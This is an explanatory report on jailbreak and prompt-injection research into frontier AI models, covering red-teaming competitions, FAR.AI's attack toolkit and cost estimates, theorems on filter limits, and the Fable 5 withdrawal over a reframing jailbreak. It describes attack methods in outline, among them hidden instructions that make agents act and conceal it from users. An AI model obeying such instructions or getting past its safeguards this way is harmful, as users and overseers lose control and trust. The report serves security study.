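The company bounties mostly concern dangerous knowledge. In Gray Swan's competitions, attackers try to make AI agents break rules, for example by disclosing a patient's medical records. In one scenario, the agent's instructions stated that its user was 14, and the attacker had to get the agent to buy a gun.

UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored a month-long competition in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), written by researchers at Gray Swan and UK AISI, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Automated judges assessed the entries, and experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart decided appeals.

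More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that the user typed directly. (The researchers call both kinds prompt injection.)

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single query was enough for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the competition. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, which took the participants far more attempts to create.

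*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that was limited to hidden instructions. In most scenarios the attacker had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply, so that the user would not notice. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

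Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the end, so there was no sign that they were running out of weaknesses to find. But they could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker would seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates do not cover attackers who can adapt over several turns, and most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off.

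Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. A three-week bounty with larger prizes followed, targeting agents in the software that customers use. Reflection, one of its sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

In a sign of progress, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But the benchmark is a fixed set of past attacks, so the repeated competitions remain useful for testing models against new ones.

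### What a missing winner can mean

Anthropic's private bounty paid an average of about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public challenge about $15. That is low pay for expert security work, and most participants earned less than the average because the money went mainly to those who succeeded. An expert with a rare technique might have kept it for a better offer. Sharma and colleagues note that participants had no reason to improve an attack once it produced answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so larger rewards might have brought out stronger attacks.

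The number of participants is a poor guide to their ability. In the competition on hidden instructions, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. If two or three such people stay away, a contest may have no winner even though hundreds enter. Confidentiality agreements like OpenAI's could put off researchers who want to publish. Secrecy is understandable when the answers concern biological weapons, but it means outsiders must trust the company's account of who took part and how hard they tried.

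Gray Swan's competitions produce thousands of successes, enough to compare models and see which attacks work on several of them. However, effort was uneven because participants could choose their targets, and a success could be as minor as an email wrongly marked as read. A bounty for universal jailbreaks focuses on a much more dangerous outcome but may produce one success or none. Over 1,000 hours without a success on Fable 5 is good evidence that its safeguards were not easy to break, but weak evidence that they would withstand an attacker with months to spend, especially as a different group had already made some progress.

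### Whether a filter can catch everything

Some computer scientists argue on mathematical grounds that no filter can stop every harmful exchange, however long a contest goes without a winner. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a forbidden way. A filter therefore cannot recognise every piece of malicious software that a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

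Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. If a filter allows some outputs and blocks others, a reversible code *g* can pair equal numbers of each, so that each blocked text *y* in the pairing has an allowed partner *g*(*y*). A user who knows the code can ask the model to write *g*(*y*), which the filter allows, and then decode it to get *y*. Since any allowed text could encode a blocked one under some code, a filter that doesn't know which codes the user has would have to block everything to stop every encoded answer.

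The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, but real models make mistakes, as the fall in Opus 4's science scores showed. An exchange classifier also has an advantage over the filter in the proof, because it can read the request in which the user explained the code. However, the attacker can disguise that request as well.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic" attacks, in which an attacker collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. No filter that judges one exchange at a time can reliably stop this, because each exchange is harmless by itself. The attacker still needs to know how the pieces fit together.

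Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address filters that are weaker than the model they protect. Companies prefer such filters because they are cheap. The main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly in such a way that opening it takes a long series of calculations. If opening the puzzle takes time *t*, the attack works when

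*t*(filter) < *t* ≤ *t*(model)

The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle inside an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a model and a set of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. This assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which has not been proven.

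Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical program. They rest on more common cryptographic assumptions (one-way functions for one, public-key encryption for the other), but apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker by using a secret key. Another theorem covers output filters, including some that run for longer than the model, when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

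The theorems prove that models with this weakness can exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as a theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2016.

The main theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic's probe uses that activity, so the theorem does not directly apply to the final Constitutional Classifiers. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that external filters alone cannot make a model safe, although access to internal activity does not guarantee safety either.

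Defenders of filters can accept all of these results, because these proofs, like Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts, give no estimate of how long an attack takes to find. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating the matter as an ordinary security problem and managing it with access controls and monitoring. Sharma and colleagues likewise present their classifiers as one of several layers of defence. If attackers have to spend 100 hours and lose several accounts to find an attack that garbles the answers, many people will give up, at least until somebody publishes a method that works.

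## The 2026 tests in which two models held

The results of two bounties are hard to compare because each bounty tests only the attacks its participants try. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same set of known jailbreak techniques against the flagship models of four companies and estimated what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each. It found many universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

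### One toolkit for every model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 techniques, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways of framing a harmful request. The others strengthen or disguise it, for example by giving the model a persona or encoding the text. The researchers rewrote published attacks instead of copying them because providers tend to block the exact wording once it has spread.

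The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tried 1,500. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

The tests used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose openly, and half were technical requests that outside specialists had checked for legitimate uses. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than four. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and then on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time, so the screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks.

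| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert used the same 67 techniques, so the higher success rate came from knowing which ones to combine.

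Two weeks earlier, the team had tested three other models. It also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but it found many for Grok 4.3. In total, the team found no universal jailbreaks for four of the seven models.

### Why biology was different

The expert found no universal jailbreaks for biological requests on any of the four flagship models, including Grok 4.5. The expert had found ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3.

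A separate check suggests one reason. When the team sent the requests without disguise, filters rejected nearly all the biological requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 80% of those to Grok 4.5 before either model could reply. They rejected none of the cyber requests. Google and SpaceXAI seem to have focused these filters on biology. Fable 5's filters rejected every request in every domain.

Such filters cannot be the whole explanation. Those on GPT-5.6 Sol rejected under 3% of the chemical requests, but the model still resisted the attacks in that domain, so its refusal training or other safeguards must have stopped them.

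The results for undisguised requests also show how strict the definition of a universal jailbreak is. Without any jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 36 technical cyber requests at least once in ten tries, and Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests across the five domains.

The automatic judges may have hidden some jailbreaks. Compared with human reviewers, they rarely labelled a harmless answer harmful, but they missed 23.6% of the harmful answers overall and 33% of those in biology. If those misses were evenly spread, an attack that worked on every biological request would have scored only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses cannot have been that even, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it first appears. This is somewhat less of a concern for the stronger models,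 because reviewers who read 100 random responses from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found no successful jailbreaks that the judges had missed.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline prices are averages per universal jailbreak, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is the amount spent on random combinations for that model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Total spending was therefore roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

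An average like this can make a model look cheaper to break than it is, because ten slight variations on one idea count as ten jailbreaks. An attacker also needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which in simplified form is:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one succeeds × attempts per candidate

The price per attempt depends on the length of the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so an exchange with 2,000 tokens each way would cost 12 cents. The imagined attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about 100 requests to be confident that they are reliable. Successful attacks that closely resemble one another also count for less in the estimate.

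| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

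When no candidate succeeded, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers instead used the highest success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no successes. For 1,000 candidates, that rate is about three in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average, which puts the lower limit on the cost at $14,200.

This limit is an average, so a lucky attacker could spend far less. It is also the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. It therefore reflects the size of FAR.AI's search more than the strength of any one model, and it cannot show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

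*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* contrasts $58 with more than $14,000, but those figures come from the two separate calculations. By the second calculation alone, the stronger models cost at least 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 in the chemical domain, and at least 24 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro in cyber. The post also describes the $58 attack as extracting harmful information in every domain, but according to the technical report, $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

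All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include only the charges for using the model, not the attacker's time or the trouble of replacing banned accounts.

### Attacks outside the test

The main omission is adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. Every prompt in the toolkit was fixed in advance, including the follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods for later because running them against every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission probably improved the results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol most.

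GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both held against FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attack combinations, but both had earlier failed against UK AISI's experts, who could adapt their attacks. The comparison is not exact, because the experts had privileged access and OpenAI had worked on the weaknesses they reported by the time FAR.AI ran its tests.

FAR.AI also held back some of its own attacks. It tested the models in chat, not as agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The missing accuracy check may matter less than it once did, since Zhu and colleagues found that jailbroken frontier models keep most of their abilities.

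All seven models were closed. FAR.AI had separately tested the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, and *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. Someone whose request Fable 5 refuses can use DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok instead.

### A floor for safeguards

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds in the toolkit from reliably producing usable help with the five kinds of harm.

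The standard is meant to be informative mainly when a model fails it, because failure shows that the model can be broken by cheap, widely known methods that other companies already block in products on sale. A model that meets the standard may still fall to an adaptive attack. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A regulator or court might also use it as evidence of what is technically achievable.

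To reach this level, the technical report recommends monitoring the model's written reasoning and internal activity, filtering inputs and outputs separately, training the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing it against combinations of attacks. The companies whose models held had spent more than a year building layered defences like these.

Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending AI against misuse. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with him, describes him as now relatively optimistic, partly because of progress in monitoring models' reasoning and internal states. It also reports that the most effective jailbreaks relied mainly on social engineering and pressure, and that scrambled text and other disguises added only a little.

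FAR.AI wrote the standard, chose the attacks and ran the tests, which weakens the standard as a neutral measure. It shared the full report with the companies before publication so that they could correct errors. It gives the details of successful attacks only to approved applicants, which is a sensible precaution but makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

### One harmful answer at a time

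*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of Anthropic's models, addressed the narrower question of whether an automated attacker could get a harmful answer to a particular request. It covers 7,826 requests in ten categories, from hate speech and fraud to hacking and child safety, but has no separate category for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

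The adaptive attack that succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% of those to Opus 4.8 was a tree search. One language model wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising and rewrote them. Another attack used a persuasive argument to reword each request once, without feedback. It succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 3.0% of those to Opus 4.8.

Much of Fable 5's advantage against the tree search came from not replying. Across the two attacks, it returned a reply in 56% of cases, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the tree search succeeded in 9.7% of cases against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty reply is as secure as a refusal, but these similar success rates suggest that the attack would succeed much more often if Anthropic made Fable 5 more willing to respond.

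A later version of the study added Fable 5.1, which did worse than Fable 5. The tree search and the persuasive rewording together succeeded in 8.2% of attempts, up from 2.7%. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by then, which may explain part of the increase. But the success rate of persuasive rewording alone rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, which seems too large a change to be due entirely to the new attacking model. A good result for one version of a model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for the next.

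The later version also replaced the original panel of three AI judges with five, because one of the three had confirmed almost every suspected jailbreak. The new judges still disagreed, with one confirming 20% of the suspected jailbreaks they reviewed and the others between 58% and 67%. If all five had to agree, Fable 5's combined rate would fall from 2.7% to 0.8%. Fable 5 would remain the most robust of the three models under any voting rule.

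### The dispute over Pliny's jailbreak

Someone known online as Pliny the Liberator, who has a long record of jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents to develop the prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

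Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious dangers. It wanted evidence that the model had given meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company also did a wider review of the model's recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

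Both sides could be largely right, since someone can get past a model's refusals without defeating the product's other safeguards. Franco's results make the first part of Pliny's claim plausible, because even automated attacks got Fable 5 to give some harmful answers. But the results are not evidence that Pliny obtained serious help with weapons.

Outsiders have little evidence with which to judge such disputes. Screenshots are easy to misattribute, and Anthropic was judging the severity of a flaw in its own product, with a commercial interest in the outcome. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that this problem is general. Companies have different procedures for reporting jailbreaks, often require confidentiality, and have an incentive to play down what researchers find. Researchers may also break a company's terms of use just by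 looking for harmful answers, and legal protections for people who report ordinary software flaws may not cover them. Gleave's organisation tests models for AI companies, so he has direct experience of these arrangements but also an interest in changing them.

### Different tests of the same models

The results for the models that held are easier to reconcile when set side by side:

| Test | Attacker | What counted as success | Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI's models |
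|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 1,500 fixed combinations | One technique working on 75% of requests in a domain | None found | None found for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Franco | A model that rewrites its prompts | A harmful answer to one request | 5.0% of requests | Not tested |
| UK AISI | Experts with privileged access | A universal jailbreak | Early progress towards one | Found for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
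| Pliny | One person using AI agents | Answers on several sensitive subjects | Disputed | Not part of the claim |

Whether Opus 4.8 counts as jailbroken depends heavily on how many requests a jailbreak must work on. Franco's tree search got harmful answers to 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model. The two results are consistent because 11.4% is far below the 75% required for a universal jailbreak, and Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for every request.

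The results also depended on the subject of the request. Both studies covered cybersecurity, and Fable 5 did well in each. The tree search succeeded on only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests. Its worst result was for misinformation, where the two attacks succeeded in 21.7% of attempts. FAR.AI did not test misinformation, and Anthropic did not build its strongest safeguards to prevent it.

The claim that every frontier model can be jailbroken is therefore true or false depending on what it means. If it means that every model can be made to give a harmful answer on at least one subject, none of these tests contradicts it. If it means that every model has a universal jailbreak for weapons or hacking, UK AISI has found such jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but none of the four tests produced one for Fable 5.

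### What zero successes can show

Finding no jailbreak does not mean that the chance of one is zero. The formula for repeated attempts also gives an upper limit on that chance. To find the largest *p* at which *N* independent attempts would still all fail 5% of the time, set

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N* when *N* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 attempts without a success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.03%. Another 10,000 attempts of the same kind might still produce three successes.

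For FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations, the limit is 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the random search alone does not rule out hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 within the toolkit. The expert's 500 failures make this less likely, because the expert's choices had worked much more often than random ones on the weaker models. But the formula does not apply to those 500, because the expert did not choose them at random.

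The attempts also have to be independent. If 10,000 prompts are 100 variations on each of 100 ideas, and variations on the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the tester learns little more than from 100 independent attempts. The limit would then be closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

An adaptive attacker is a deeper problem, because the calculation covers only future attempts drawn from the same pool as the test. Someone who reads the model's replies and changes the prompt is drawing from a different pool and moving towards prompts that work. Testing more attempts from the original pool would tighten the limit, but the limit would still not apply to that attacker.

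Franco's figures show how large the error can be. Ready-made disguises succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts on Fable 5. If those attempts had been independent and random, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 0.06%. But the tree search worked on 393 of the 7,826 requests, while the disguises worked on at most 17.

Jailbreaks sometimes work on newer models too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November 2026 a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting forbidden help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. The attempts were single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and a jailbreak did not have to be universal to count as a success.

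Gray Swan also held a public competition that month in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and got them to break their rules 157,308 times. Nearly three-quarters of the participants, 3,329 people, never succeeded. Many of them may have tried only briefly, but a company that had recruited testers only from that group would have found no successful attacks.

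## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 off the market because of a reported jailbreak. The model had been on sale for three days and stayed offline for nearly three weeks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the government's action the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

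### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defending software against attack. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on an essay in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that governments should block or reverse the release of advanced models that fail to meet high safety standards.

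Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. After the model refused a request, they presented it as ordinary software maintenance, and the model then found security flaws in the code they gave it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem on 11 June in a call with White House officials about another matter. An Amazon spokesperson told The Next Web (2026) that it was "not uncommon" for governments to ask the company about security risks.

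At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

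### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised the president, gave the government's side that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks also said the jailbreak helped make a cyber weapon work and described the export order as a last resort.

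Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave a very different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic later published tests of that last claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also discloses that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact the first statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

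These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. According to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. A test on such code cannot show whether the technique would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such ability, but it was again judging its own product.

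Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, agreed that the jailbreak was easy. But according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, she thought that finding and repairing flaws was the most valuable thing a model could do for defenders, and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

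The government's concern was still reasonable. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out, Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If anyone could easily get past them, the public would in effect have Mythos 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, notes that according to Anthropic's safety report, UK AISI got a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days.

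The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The Next Web cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a jailbreak matters much less for a model with fewer safeguards to bypass.

### Anthropic on perfect resistance

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic wrote that it suspected perfect jailbreak resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider". It said narrow jailbreaks could get past every safeguard in the industry, and it expected people to eventually find universal ones too. On 30 June it repeated its view from the launch that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model.

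Anthropic therefore aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to detect successful ones quickly. For Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, which some customers disliked. Its classifiers also block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", so someone who gets slightly past them will usually only get answers to harmless requests. Anthropic said this was the case with Amazon's jailbreak.

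Anthropic warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, they would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but UK AISI's record of jailbreaking every system it tested supports the prediction. In *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, Anselm Küsters of the European think tank cep similarly argued that the same standard would require restrictions on almost all frontier models, and that a government applying it selectively was using it as a political tool.

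### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement with immediate effect by writing to a single company.

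Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal authority was plausible. The main difficulty is that a person abroad sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

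Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce used a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreign nationals. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though experts can laboriously work back from it to the original code.

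An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions in Congress. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the other departments that normally review export licences had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

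Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objected mainly to the procedure. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian complained that the government had published no threshold or technical findings and had given Anthropic no way to contest the decision. Anthropic made a similar complaint, while accepting that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

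### The new classifier

Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the change may make little difference to someone looking for such flaws. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often, as Moussouris had feared.

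CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the department restricted the model. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

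### Reactions in Europe

European customers had lost access along with everyone else. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder. Newman (2026) reported in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, had called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk.

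Most of the political debate was about dependence on American technology. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for European AI from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, disagreed and said Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were insufficient. She was unusual in addressing whether a model with such weaknesses should be on the market.

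The order was issued under US export law, so European regulators and courts do not have to follow it when they interpret the AI Act. The Act gives the Commission its own powers to restrict a model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the argument in June was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic therefore began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic published an early draft after Fable 5's return, with four axes:

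| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | Works on many targets or types of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
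| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores places a jailbreak at one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

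Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. The same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers can find it without the model.

Amazon's jailbreak would probably get a low rating for the same reason. It was easy to use, but Anthropic says it gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. Anthropic has therefore helped write a scale on which its most damaging incident would probably look minor. That does not make the scale wrong, and Amazon's involvement provides some balance, although Amazon is an investor in Anthropic.

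Because the baseline moves as open-weight models improve, a jailbreak of a closed model can drop to a lower level even though nobody has fixed it. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much one jailbreak adds to the danger. But a company could also use a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to treat its own failures as unimportant.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) calls the four axes a solid foundation but warns that security teams have often misused CVSS by fixing the flaws with the highest scores first, without checking whether anyone was exploiting them or whether the affected computers mattered. The CJS scale could cause the same problem because it leaves out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, even if the same technique works on both.

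The article also argues that an independent body should maintain the scale, since companies would otherwise be rating failures of their own models. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project.

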